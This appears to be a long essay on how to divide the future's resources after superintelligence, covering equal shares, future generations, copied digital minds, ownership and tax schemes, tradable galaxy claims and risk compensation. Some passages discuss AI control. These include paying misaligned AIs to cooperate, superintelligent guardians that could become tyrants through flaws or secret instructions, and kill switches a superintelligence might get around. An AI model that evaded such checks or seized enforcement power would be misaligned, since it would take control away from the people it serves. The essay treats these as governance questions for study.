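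A mild example is AI 2040, whose central agreement is between the United States and China, because only they have the chips and companies to build advanced AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander writes that other countries also get a share of the wealth AI produces. He calls this a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, since they could do little about AI on their own. If the two powers instead took half of space each and divided it equally among their citizens, an American would get about 12 times as much as under an equal split among everyone on Earth, a Chinese citizen would get about 3 times as much, and everyone else would get nothing.

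The rule also changes how people behave before the division. AI 2040's supplement on space warns that people who expect to get what they can bargain for will spend the most dangerous years competing for bargaining power instead of cooperating to reduce risk. For example, a government will try to raise its chance of winning to 90% if it expects to need odds that high in the bargaining.

Power will affect how resources are divided, whatever philosophers recommend, because the strongest parties can refuse a rule that gives them too little. But a modest share may be enough for them to agree. In *Introducing Plan A*, China agrees to a deal partly because it is losing the race and would welcome a tie, and the United States agrees because it fears losing control of AI. Both would rather have a modest share of a surviving world than a large share of a ruined one, and they could accept equal shares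 for everybody for the same reason.

### People born later

All five rules leave out people who have not been born yet. If the 8 billion people now alive divide everything, anyone born later gets only what an owner chooses to give them. Critics of equal shares call this a tyranny of the present, because it would make everyone alive in one decade an oligarch over all later generations.

Children have always been born into a world that other people own, and they come to own it when those people die and leave it to them. If AI ends ageing, the owners may never die, and a person born in the year 3000 could live for a million years in a world that still belongs to others.

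Rawls's original position seems to count against giving everything to people alive now. He supposed that the people in it do not know which generation they belong to, and concluded that each generation owes something to the next. If 8 trillion people come later, someone who might be anyone, present or future, has about a one in a thousand chance of being alive now, so she would not give everything to the present generation. She might still let it keep a good deal. If people alive now kept a tenth and later people divided the rest equally, each person alive now would get over 100 times as much as each later person.

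Some people refuse to reason from behind a veil of ignorance. One defence of favouring the present is that people alive now have every reason to pursue what they want, and that a utilitarian who wants to help future people should use her own share to do so. Its proponents add that people in the far future may differ so much from today's humans, perhaps by redesigning their own minds, that it makes no sense to imagine being one of them. They also argue that a superintelligence advising the owners will find any good argument for giving future people more, so nobody needs to promise anything now.

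The last point is the most doubtful because it depends on owners being willing to listen. An owner who has told his AI to keep his opinions as they are will never change his mind, however good the argument.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone who exists or will exist either way. People who hold this view have less reason to set resources aside so that more people can be born. But nearly everyone expects people to be born anyway, and they will need resources to live on, whoever they turn out to be.

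People alive now will probably insist on a large share, since they are the ones who have to agree to the allocation. One reader of AI Futures Project's scenario did not know what proportion of the universe they would demand, but said he would be surprised if it was all of it. If their wants are mostly satiable, they might give up nine-tenths of space and barely notice. Later rounds of allocation could then give that space to people who were not around for the first.

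### Copies

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and may have interests of its own. If digital minds count as people, a per-head rule fails because they can copy themselves. Suppose one makes 1,000 copies of herself the night before the count. The next morning, 1,001 minds have the same memories and equally good claims, and together they get 1,001 shares.

If every mind gets an equal share, one person who makes a thousand copies of themselves reduces everyone else's share by about one part in 8 million, too little to notice. But if one person in a thousand does this, there are 16 billion claimants, and that small group and its copies hold half of everything. If everybody does it, each mind gets about a thousandth of what it would have had, no group gains anything, and the money spent on computers to run the copies is wasted.

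Shulman and Bostrom describe the same problem for a basic income, a regular payment to everyone that many people propose as an answer to unemployment caused by AI. Digital minds could multiply until the money ran out. If every mind got the same amount, the payment would fall below what a human needs to survive, towards the much smaller cost of running a digital mind. If the payments went where they did the most good, they would go to the cheapest minds, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day would run a digital mind for a year. Digital minds would also be a large majority of voters, so they could change property laws.

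The obvious fix is to count a mind and its copies as one claimant. The 1,001 minds would then split one share, and copying would gain them nothing. Shulman and Bostrom suggest something similar for elections, where someone who copies herself might have to share her vote with the copies.

They test such limits by asking whether people would accept them for humans. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely restrict it. They might require parents to set aside enough money for each child's needs in advance, or issue a limited number of permits. If people would accept those limits for humans, similar limits on digital minds are not discrimination.

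However, copies diverge over time. After 50 years, one of the 1,001 may have her own friends, work and politics, and would reasonably resent having a thousandth of a vote because of one decision her original made. Shulman and Bostrom also discuss a principle that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status however they came to exist. Her thousandth of a share would still be worth about 13 million Suns at the most generous estimate, so she wouldn't be poor, but her complaint about the vote is harder to answer.

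A rule that applies only to copies would also be easy to evade. Someone could change a few memories in each duplicate, or design a thousand new minds from scratch that agree with him about everything.

A better rule would give one share to everyone alive on a date before the rule was announced, and require anyone who later creates a mind, whether a copy, a new design or a child, to give it at least a minimum amount from their own share. If the minimum were one-thousandth of a share, an owner could create about a thousand minds before running out. This would stop the race to copy minds and give each newcomer some resources of their own. People who want many children would have less for themselves, but with a share of two and a half galaxies, few parents would run short.

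### Minds with stronger claims

Some digital minds might deserve more than one share each. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it gets far more well-being than any human from the same resources. Such a mind might think thousands of times faster than a person and so experience thousands of years in one. It might need no housing or medicine, or feel pleasures that human brains can't produce. Nozick had imagined creatures like this as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require everyone else to sacrifice themselves for them.

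*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticises the essay for failing to distinguish a single mind that may have a stronger claim than any human from a great many ordinary minds that may have a stronger claim collectively. The difference matters for the choice of rule. Taking new minds' shares out of their makers' shares addresses the problem of large numbers, but not the problem of a single mind that would benefit a million times more than a human from the same galaxy.

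Equal shares ignore the greater claim of super-beneficiaries, minds that benefit far more from resources than humans do. A rule that sent resources wherever they did the most good would leave humans with nothing. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A utilitarian would think this almost perfect, and Shulman and Bostrom expect ordinary humans to find it at least 90% as good as humans keeping everything.

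That estimate is about right for most people. If everyone alive today split 0.01% of space equally, each person would get a ten-thousandth of an equal share of the whole, or about 1.3 million Suns. Someone with satiable preferences would hardly notice the loss. Someone with logarithmic preferences would keep about 88% of the benefit of a full share, but someone with linear preferences would lose 99.99% of it.

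Humans could avoid the conflict by not creating super-beneficiaries, and the philosopher Nicholas Agar has made a similar argument against creating beings with stronger claims than ours. Many people who care about total happiness would consider it a terrible waste not to create them. Humans could also design digital minds that are happy to let us keep a protected share. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to the support societies already give to groups that are expensive to look after, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

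They are less sure that it is acceptable to design someone's preferences so that she agrees. Most people approve of teaching children to respect their elders but would object if parents genetically engineered their children to be obedient. If humans build the minds that will judge the division, those minds' approval is very little evidence that it is fair.

The question also applies, on a smaller scale, to existing AIs, because some of them may earn a reward. AI 2040 includes deals that reward misaligned AIs for cooperating. When one reader asked why aligned AIs should get nothing, another answered that an aligned AI already wants what humans want, so it would have little use for a reward. AI Futures Project replied that it would want to reward aligned AIs too, partly because many systems will fall in between. Rewarding only misaligned AIs would also create a bad incentive. An AI that shares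 10% of human values should be better off if it comes to share 98%, and it wouldn't be if it lost its reward as a result.

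## Making the shares work: ownership schemes, trade and enforcement

A rule for dividing the future leaves open what people would receive. An equal share could be a yearly payment, a block of stock or the title to some stars, and its owner might or might not be allowed to sell it. Governments would face these choices on Earth first, because automated companies would earn enormous incomes long before anyone reached another star.

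### How much control citizens get

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces the income. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do people's jobs.)

| Scheme | What a citizen gets | What she can do if someone threatens her income |
|---|---|---|
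| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of capital | Nothing |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | Vote |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from capital the state owns | Vote for the government that controls the fund |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of her own | Vote as a shareholder, and collect dividends wherever the company moves |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, and a device that controls some of the machines | Switch the machines off |

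The schemes can all pay the same amount. The world's wealth is now at most $560 trillion. A fund that owned a tenth of it and earned 5% a year could pay each of 8 billion people up to $350 a year. At the same rate of return, a 10% tax on all capital income would raise as much. If wealth grew a hundredfold, either one could pay up to $35,000 a year. The schemes differ only when a government stops paying or a company leaves the country to avoid the tax.

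People who distrust basic income worry about those cases. Workers have power over owners because they can stop production by going on strike, and they would lose that power if robots did the work. Citizens who could switch off some of the robots would regain it. If they could switch off a tenth of all machines, the owners would be better off paying them anything up to a tenth of output than losing it. But the threat fails if somebody finds a way around the switches, and a superintelligence probably could. Trammell and Ho include the idea mainly to show how far control could go, since a device that can destroy vital equipment is itself dangerous.

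Trammell and Ho also think the worry about basic income may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already support many people whose work the economy doesn't value much, above all the elderly. This support lasts because each taxpayer helps fund a legal system that catches others who cheat. Philanthropy could in principle last in a similar way, if owners of robots refused to deal with anyone who stopped giving, but one shock or a renegotiation among the rich could end it. They know of nobody who proposes to rely on it.

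LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more optimistic about existing institutions. Karl Marx saw wages falling and capital becoming more concentrated, and predicted a crisis, but wages are now far higher than in his time and political power is more widely spread. LawAI credits liberal institutions, such as property rights and democratic government, which had also helped the early industrial countries to industrialize. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because factories still needed workers at the time. Pensioners are a better precedent because they are supported after they stop working, although people who pay for pensions expect to grow old themselves, whereas robot owners don't expect to become poor.

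Trammell and Ho offer three reasons against governments giving citizens cash to buy the capital they may need to be safe. First, people who grew up living on wages may save too little. Second, a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers, especially in private companies. Third, sales that concentrate ownership can harm people who took no part in them. Someone who sells her shares to a trillionaire gets the whole price, while the harm from his greater power is spread across everyone. The same problem arises when people can sell galaxies.

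### Company promises and open investment

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested a more binding kind of corporate philanthropy called the Windfall Clause. AI companies would sign a contract to hand over part of any profits above a threshold, such as 1% of the world's annual output. That output is now about $120 trillion, so a company would first have to make a profit of $1.2 trillion in a year, far more than any company ever has.

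Suppose, for illustration, that the contract took half of everything above that line. A company that earned a tenth of world output would owe $5.4 trillion, or $675 for each person alive. If output grew a hundredfold and the proportions stayed the same, each person's share would be $67,500. But ten companies that each earned 0.9% of world output would owe nothing, although together they earned nearly as much as the single company. A company that never signed would also owe nothing, and collecting from one that did sign would require a court that could enforce the contract against a company richer than most countries.

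*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes spreading ownership before the profits arrive. One or more AI companies would sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide, including rival powers, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Some shares could carry many more votes than others, so foreigners could share fully in the profits without having equal control. The host government could still regulate the company or stop a dangerous product, but it would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, drive out foreign shareholders or impose punitive taxes.

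Promises like these are easy to break, so Bostrom would also put some of the data centres in other countries, which could seize them if the host went back on its word. He mentions a mechanism that could disable critical hardware if enough of the parties agreed. But he relies mostly on self-interest. Property law is old and well tested, and if powerful people everywhere own part of the company, they have personal reasons to defend it.

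Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a national project. If the United States nationalised AI and every American had an equal stake, the 4.2% of humanity who are American would own everything, and the global Gini coefficient would be about 0.96, compared with his estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for global stock ownership. Taxes on profits and dividends would spread the money further in many countries. Poor people could buy very little, but he asks what realistic alternative would give them more, and suggests that charities or governments could buy shares on their behalf.

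The comparison leaves out when people buy. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion while most investors doubt that it will succeed, and $100 trillion once they are sure. Someone who can buy only at the higher price gets an ordinary return from then on, and the hundredfold gain goes to earlier shareholders. Opening the company to everyone lets latecomers buy at a fair price, which is worth much less to them than a gift of shares. It helps people without savings only if someone buys shares for them early.

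Bostrom's guarantees also make it more likely that an authority will respect a saver's claim to part of space. But they make it harder to correct the distribution later, because a tax large enough to do so might look like the confiscation that the government had promised to avoid.

### Taxing capital, robots and stars

To counter ever-growing inequality, Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital or capital income, which countries would have to apply worldwide. Stopping inequality from growing would take a much lower tax than eliminating it, because the tax would only have to offset the difference in how fast fortunes grow. At a 30% return, the wealth of a family that reinvests 90% of its income grows three percentage points a year faster than that of a family that reinvests 80%, so a yearly tax of about 3% on the first family's wealth would keep the ratio between their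 fortunes constant.

Economists usually object that workers end up paying much of a tax on capital. If a delivery firm buys fewer vans because of the tax, its drivers produce less and earn less. This objection is serious in Albrecht's Scenario A, where production still needs people, and weaker in Scenario B. It hardly matters in Scenario C, where wages are a vanishing part of income, so the case for the tax depends on how complete automation is. A government that raised the tax in 2027 because it expected full automation might lower wages for decades before full automation arrived.

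Even in Scenario C, the tax could slow growth. Suppose the return is again 30%, owners reinvest 90% of what they keep, and the government taxes capital income at 20%. The owners' wealth would grow by 21.6% a year instead of 27%, so after ten years it would be about 7 times its starting size instead of 11. This slowdown assumes the government spends the revenue at once. If it put the revenue into a wealth fund that also reinvested 90% of what it received, total capital would grow as fast as before and the public would own more of it each year, but the fund's payments would be small at first.

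Tax avoidance would be harder to deal with, because a factory with no workers doesn't need a town, a school or dockers, and its owner can move it to whichever country taxes least. Owning shares in the factory protects the public better than taxing it, because a fund or a citizen receives dividends wherever the factory goes.

Governments could also tax things that stay scarce. In the AI 2040 scenario, participating countries limit how many robots and AI chips each may have, so companies need permits. Bayesian Investor's review, *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), puts the American limit for 2032 at 80 million robots and the price of a robot permit at about $200,000, which the reviewer thinks is too low. If permits lasted a year and the government sold all of them, they would bring in $16 trillion, or about $47,000 per American. That is close to the $45,000 citizen's dividend that Bayesian Investor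 reports for the same year. Astral Codex Ten instead has the dividend starting at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million in 2035.

The second pair of figures implies a 64-fold rise in two years, while the scenario's economy, growing by about 80% a year, would only slightly more than triple. Either the dividend takes a rapidly growing share of output, or the dollars mostly measure computing power, to which the scenario pegs the payment. The peg matters more than the starting amount, because a payment that rose only with consumer prices would become about 350 times smaller relative to output after ten years of 80% growth.

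*Georgism in Space* (Harsimony, 2022) extends the idea of taxing scarce resources to space. The 19th-century economist Henry George held that people should keep what they make but share the rent of land, since nobody made the land. A cosmic land value tax would charge owners for the matter, energy and territory they hold and pay the proceeds to everyone as a dividend, so people could benefit from a galaxy without owning it.

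Harsimony is concerned about setting the tax rate. If it is too high, people will settle space slowly and permanently lose distant parts of it, and if it is too low, they will put too much capital into expansion. Going slowly loses only about three galaxies a year, so it would be reasonable to err towards a high tax. Collecting the dividend is harder. An owner ten billion light years away could never send energy back to Earth, so she would have to pay the tax before she left or pay it to people who live near her.

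### Letting people sell their galaxies

The AI Futures Project put the details of AI 2040's tradable claims on space in an epilogue and a supplement. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project worried that describing the type of auction that decides who gets how many galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. Critics of the scheme report that the supplement discusses making people wait before they sell their claims, though it describes even that as somewhat paternalistic. It also discusses releasing space gradually, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium.

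The epilogue accepts that rich people would end up with more of space, because they could buy other people's claims. One critic compares this to Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy.

The comparison fits the design of the scheme better than its circumstances. Russians sold their vouchers while inflation was destroying their savings, and many needed the money for food. Some of the largest fortunes also came from later auctions, in which insiders bought valuable companies for very little. People who already received a citizen's dividend of $25,000 would be under much less pressure to sell. They would still have trouble judging the price, because nobody has ever used a galaxy.

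A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, doubts that many people would sell, because if everyone on Earth gets a claim at the same time, there may not be enough money to buy more than a small minority of them, even from owners who care only a little about their part of the universe. The arithmetic partly supports this. If buyers spent everything that people own today, $560 trillion, they could pay $70,000 for each of 8 billion claims, so nobody could buy most of space at a high price.

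However, buyers might be able to pay a low price. If half of humanity would accept $5,000 for a claim, buyers could get half of the reachable universe for $20 trillion, less than 4% of the world's wealth. About 42% of the adults in UBS's sample have less than $10,000, so $5,000 would tempt many of them. Competition would push the price up, but only if there were many buyers and they didn't collude. A waiting period would help by giving people time to become richer and to find out what their claims were worth.

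Someone who mainly wants health and comfort could be right to sell their share to a buyer with linear preferences, who gains far more from the extra stars. Distance creates more room for trade, because some people would value a galaxy ten billion light years away nearly as much as one five million light years away, while others, who want to live much as humans do now, would give up both for a nicer house. If each group gets what it wants most, both are better off by their own standards.

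Selling shares of space may leave other people worse off, as can happen when people sell company shares. If people can sell freely, space will gradually move from those with satiable preferences, who want only a limited amount, to those with linear preferences, who value each additional unit as much as the last. Some buyers will want to fill it with happy lives and others will want to be worshipped there, but both can buy it at the same price.

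### Shares that nobody can sell

The same critic would forbid the sale of whatever determines how long a person can live. Owners also could not borrow against it or rent it out for a thousand years. The law already limits some transfers like these. People may not sell themselves into slavery or, in most countries, sell their organs. Americans can't sign over their Social Security benefits, and some trusts prevent heirs from signing away future payments.

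A ban would deprive people of all the trades just described. A complete ban would even stop someone from exchanging a distant galaxy for a nearby star. If the law allowed exchanges but not sales, an owner could trade a galaxy for a dim star and accept a gift of money on the side. She could also keep the title and promise to run the galaxy as the buyer wished. Courts could refuse to enforce such promises, which would make them risky for the buyer but wouldn't prevent them all.

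The critic doubts that unsold galaxies would lie idle, since owners could at least have them mined and the output sent home. On Ord's figures, that would work for at most a tenth of them, because only about 2 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies are close enough for anything to come back, even at the speed of light. Owners of the rest would have to go there, send somebody, or use the galaxy for something that doesn't depend on getting anything back.

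A much weaker ban on selling shares would protect people almost as well. The argument for inalienable shares is about lifespans, and one star could in principle keep a human brain going for around $10^{35}$ years. If the law let people sell all but the last thousandth of an equal share, each person would still have about 13 million Suns at the most generous estimate. A satiable person wouldn't notice the difference, and 99.9% of space would remain open to trade.

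This doesn't help with the concentration of power, because someone could still buy nearly everything above the minimum. A cap on how much one person may own would address that more directly, but people could get around it, as with any limit on ownership, by buying through friends or through minds they had created.

Advice might achieve some of what a ban on sales would. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a reader suggested, for a different purpose, that people should be warned whenever they would certainly wish later that they had been. Applied to sales, this rule would let a person sell her galaxy for $5,000 after an honest adviser had told her what it would probably sell for in a century. It wouldn't protect someone who listened and sold anyway, and the adviser would have to work for her rather than for the buyer.

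### Releasing space in stages

Another way to limit the damage from a bad division is to divide only part of space at first, so that later rounds could fix whatever had gone wrong. The proposed timetables for this differ enormously.

The critic of the epilogue would hand out everything within 1,000 light years now and let a future contest or civic process assign each further shell of 1,000 light years. The first round would cover roughly ten million stars, about one for every 800 people. Each person's share would supply far more energy than anybody uses today. These stars are at most one part in a hundred trillion of those within reach, so nearly all the rest would be left to assign later.

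The problem is with the later rounds. The reachable universe extends for 16.5 billion light years, so there would be 16.5 million rounds, which would take 1.65 billion years at one round a century. If galaxies kept moving out of reach at the present rate, about a quarter would be unreachable by then, and these would be the distant ones left for the last rounds. Half of the total volume lies more than 13 billion light years away. Later shells would have to be much thicker, or the rounds much closer together.

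The supplement's version avoids this at the start, because its second round comes after 100 years and its third after 1,000. But if each wait were ten times longer than the one before, the last tenth would not be allocated for ten billion years, when most of it would be out of reach. Ten rounds held a century apart would take 900 years and lose about 2,700 galaxies. That is long enough to see whether the first owners kept their agreements, though it may be too short to learn how people use galaxies they have only just reached.

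Anyone who gets a lot of space in the first round can use it to win a contest in the second, or to pressure the officials who run it. Later rounds could give less to people who already have more, and they would need a rule to stop anyone from winning by making copies of themselves. Somebody also has to keep the undivided reserve of 18 billion galaxies empty until the later rounds, because anyone with a launcher could try to claim some of it.

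### A guardian on every probe

On Earth, a person whose neighbour takes her land can call the police, but in space, distance makes this kind of enforcement nearly useless. If somebody conquered a settled galaxy, its neighbours might take millions of years to find out and prepare a response, and each would have good reason to leave the response to the others. A message from Andromeda takes two and a half million years to reach Earth. Forethought cites a historical comparison by Kevin Kohler, who found that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months.

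Forethought therefore wants every probe that leaves the Solar System to carry a superintelligent guardian responsible for enforcement. It calls this guardian a nightwatchman, after Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people, property and contracts. The AI Futures Project's supplement briefly suggests the same thing as a way to stop colonies from seizing others' resources.

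The guardian would start with more power than anyone else in the new colony and would keep that lead by monitoring the growth of industry and the creation of other advanced AIs. Every further probe would have to carry a copy of the guardian. It would enforce a short universal code and otherwise leave the inhabitants to govern themselves. The code would protect other people's property and forbid both suffering on an enormous scale and anything that could destroy the universe. The code could also limit the speed of expansion, since rival settlers might otherwise burn up whole stars to reach the next galaxy first.

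Defence alone wouldn't be enough, even if every owner could easily hold off an attack. Some physicists take seriously the possibility of vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered space expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that a very advanced civilisation could trigger it on purpose. No defence could stop the bubble, and nobody could punish the person who triggered it.

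The number of settlements makes this worse. Let $p$ be the chance that a given star system ever does something catastrophic and $N$ the number of systems. If they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}$$

With $10^{21}$ stars, the low end of Ord's range, the chance stays below 1% only if $p$ is below about $10^{-23}$. Good upbringing can't make settlers that reliable. If physics doesn't allow anybody to destroy the universe, then $p$ is zero for that danger, but cruelty and reckless expansion don't require unusual physics.

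The guardian could also make trade between galaxies possible. Forethought describes a deal in which an owner on Earth devotes some resources to producing happiness, which an owner in Andromeda cares about, and the owner in Andromeda runs copies of the owner on Earth in return. From Earth, computers running the copies would look much like computers doing something else. If the owner in Andromeda cheated, the owner on Earth would keep his side of the deal for more than two million years before he found out, so cheating would be worthwhile. If a guardian at each end checked the work, both owners could safely agree to the deal. Guardians might also collect taxes for common projects, though Forethought is less sure about that.

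The code's protection of individuals would be harder to write. AI 2040 bans slavery and torture everywhere, but according to the supplement, advanced AI might have to think a lot to find the exact boundaries, since they depend on questions such as which experiences count as bad. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* also suggests a right to leave. This would help someone who hates the society she was born into if the guardian lets her find out about other places and gives her passage to one, but it would do little for someone whose parents raised her never to want to go. The same commenter thinks a rule against brainwashing would be harder to define.

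Guardians have to be there from the beginning, because any that left after fast, self-copying probes might never catch up, or might lose to a colony that had centuries to build defences. Slow probes that can't copy themselves could go earlier without much danger. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar guardian as the central part of a treaty between the United States and China to prevent an all-out race to superintelligence. The treaty would also give people some experience of living under a guardian before they sent billions of copies to places nobody could watch.

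### When the guardian is the danger

Inhabitants can't remove a guardian that can always defeat them, even if it becomes a tyrant. A bug, a badly written code or someone's secret instructions could turn it into one, and if every guardian were identical, this would happen everywhere.

Using different designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one design is flawed. Suppose that each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. With a single design, there is a 1% chance that every colony has a flawed guardian. With 100 independent designs, each covering a hundredth of space, it is almost impossible that all of them fail, but the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Using many designs is better if the flaw makes a guardian oppress its own colony, but far worse if the flaw lets a colony set off vacuum decay, because one bad design is then enough to destroy many of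 the colonies that use other designs. Forethought sees no way to avoid this trade-off completely.

Updates to the guardians' code create a similar problem. Without updates, any mistake would be permanent, and people in the year 3 million would live under rules from the 21st century. But if guardians changed their rules on orders from whoever counted as a legitimate authority, anyone who captured that authority or forged its messages would eventually control every colony within range. Forethought suggests that people vote on new prohibitions but doesn't say who could vote. As space expands, distant colonies will also stop receiving messages from the centre, so their guardians would have to keep the last version they had.

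People would also have to accept being watched. A guardian might need to inspect every large industrial site in its star system, though perhaps not every home. Inspection could be lighter for minor duties such as paying galactic taxes, since a few people avoiding them would do little harm.

Forethought suggests that guardians might switch themselves off once people have settled everything within reach and the galaxies have drifted too far apart for a disaster in one to spread to another. It adds that most lives might be lived after that point, so most people would never be under surveillance. But in that case the ban on extreme cruelty would protect only the minority who lived earlier, and Forethought concedes that the shutdown would do nothing to prevent suffering. If stopping torture is one of the main reasons to have guardians, it is hard to see why they should switch off before most people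 have lived.

Forethought's support depends on whether anyone can build an AI that provably enforces the narrow code and nothing else. Without that guarantee, it would probably oppose the scheme, and it would not trust any present government with such power. The alternative would be to launch no fast probes until someone could provide the guarantee. That would still require an authority strong enough to stop every launch, but it would be a single authority, at most a few light hours away, where people could see what it was doing.

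## Counting the risks and losses as well as the gains

An equal division of space can still be unfair, because people have to survive the arrival of superintelligence to receive their shares, and most have no say in whether to take that risk. Suppose the directors of an AI company skip a year of safety tests and so raise the chance that everyone dies from, say, 10% to 20%. If everyone survives and a government splits the galaxies equally, a farmer in Bolivia gets as much as the directors do, even though they chose to take an extra risk that she would probably have refused.

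Without an equal split, the mismatch is much larger. A shareholder with $1 billion would start with about 15,000 times an equal share and the farmer with almost nothing, though the same catastrophe would kill them both. One reader of Bostrom's proposal to sell shares in AI companies worldwide found such a windfall hard to accept because the reader thought the people receiving it had made extinction more likely.

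### Compensation for a risk nobody asked about

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only to benefit all of humanity and serve widely shared ethical ideals. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he had both moral and self-interested reasons for wanting fair outcomes. He also thought it best to start cooperating early, while nobody knows who will gain most from it.

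In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) argue that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the danger, so fairness requires that she, like everyone else alive at the time, also get a reasonable part of the benefits if things turn out well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, especially if nobody could pay in full after the harm, for example because the victim would be dead. They add that governments shouldn't apply the principle too strictly, because an inventor who had to pay for every danger she created, but earned nothing from the benefits to strangers, would invent too little.

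How much the builders owe the girl depends on the size of the risk. Let $p$ be the chance that superintelligence kills her, $\ell$ the value of the life she would have without it, and $b$ the extra value she gets if it goes well. She gains on average if

$$(1-p)(\ell+b)>\ell, \quad\text{or}\quad b>\frac{p}{1-p}\,\ell$$

If a person faces a 1% risk of death, the extra benefit has to be worth about 1% of the rest of her life to make up for it, and a modest yearly income would probably be enough for someone poor. At a 20% risk, the benefit has to be worth a quarter of the rest of her life, and at 90%, nine times as much as the rest of her life. The argument from risk therefore sets a minimum for each person, which can be far below an equal share if the risk is small. If the risk is large, there may be no number of galaxies that would be enough for someone with satiable preferences.

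Compensating someone for a harm is also different from getting her consent. Nozick considered a rule that would let people harm others as long as they paid full compensation. He objected that people would still be afraid. Someone who knows that a stranger might break his arm next month will worry even if he expects to be fully compensated, and so will everyone else who might be attacked.

Nozick also thought that people who ban someone's risky activity can owe that person compensation. If a society forbids someone with epilepsy to drive, for example, it should help pay for other transport. By the same reasoning, people who delay superintelligence to make it safer might owe something to patients who die of diseases it could have cured.

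### Promising a share in advance

A fund that paid only victims of extinction would never pay anyone, because either everyone would be dead or the danger would have passed without any victims. The only possible compensation for the risk is therefore a share of future resources that people are promised beforehand and collect if they survive.

Promising to share the gains doesn't make failure any worse for the people who promise. The directors who skipped the tests would die in a catastrophe whether or not they had promised the farmer a share. The promise makes the gamble fairer to her, but it discourages the directors from gambling only if her share reduces their own gains.

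An agreement to share the gains also has to be binding. A commenter on the common good principle expected everyone to support it until someone got ahead and kept the gains. Bostrom and colleagues see an opportunity in the years before that happens. Most people would prefer a decent income for certain to a small chance of a fortune, so while the winners are unknown, nearly everyone should welcome a scheme that works like insurance. In their example, 5% of the world's output gives every person $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare. For 8 billion people, the income alone would require world output to be about 53 times today's.

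Philosophers disagree about whether good prospects beforehand can justify a risk at all. The main dispute is among contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon in thinking that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging an act by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt. Other contractualists judge it by how people actually end up. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) sets out a dilemma. If people may object on the basis of actual outcomes, most public policy is hard to justify, since people die even on good roads. If only prospects count, contractualism becomes hard to tell apart from adding up everyone's gains and losses.

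*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the version based on prospects can't explain why people who get hurt should receive compensation. If a risk was in someone's interest when she took it, it is hard to see what new complaint she has once she is injured.

This matters less for extinction than for driving, because there is no unlucky minority when everyone lives or dies together. It matters a lot for smaller disasters. If somebody uses AI to start a pandemic that kills 10 million people, the survivors will include orphans and people with lasting injuries. Equal shares would give them no more than people who lost nothing, so a fair scheme would need a separate fund for them.

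One strict rule would allow a risky activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it. Developing superintelligence would be hard to justify under that rule even if everyone got the same share, because people's prospects without superintelligence are so different.

### A 20-year-old and a dying 80-year-old

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people alive now, a perspective that favours speed. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he had already made this point about speed in his 2014 book.

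He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine brings everyone's risk of death down to that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching now rather than never then adds years on average if the chance $x$ that everyone dies satisfies

$$(1-x)\times 1400>40$$

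or in other words, if it is below 97%.

In practice, people can also launch later, when more safety work has made it less dangerous. Let $m_0$ be someone's yearly risk of death before the launch, $m_1$ her risk after a successful one, and $r$ the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the danger. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer but exposes her to another year of ordinary mortality. In Bostrom's model, the two balance when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

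$$P^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

The table applies this to three people. It assumes that a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone and that ten years of work would reduce this chance to 5%, so $r$ is about 14%. It also assumes life expectancies for the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old.

| | Healthy 20-year-old | Average person | Dying 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years left without superintelligence | 60 | 40 | 1 |
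| Launching now beats never launching if the risk is below | 96% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Expected years if launched now | 1,120 | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| Expected years if launched in ten years | 1,331 | 1,045 | 1 |
| Stop waiting when the risk falls to | Near 0%, while she is young | 15% | 88% |

All three should prefer launching now to never launching, but they disagree about how long to wait. The 20-year-old's risk of death is already as low as medicine would make it, so until she gets older, she loses almost nothing by waiting. The 80-year-old has only about a 37% chance of living another year, so she would do better to launch today even if one year of work removed all the danger. The average person should wait about two years.

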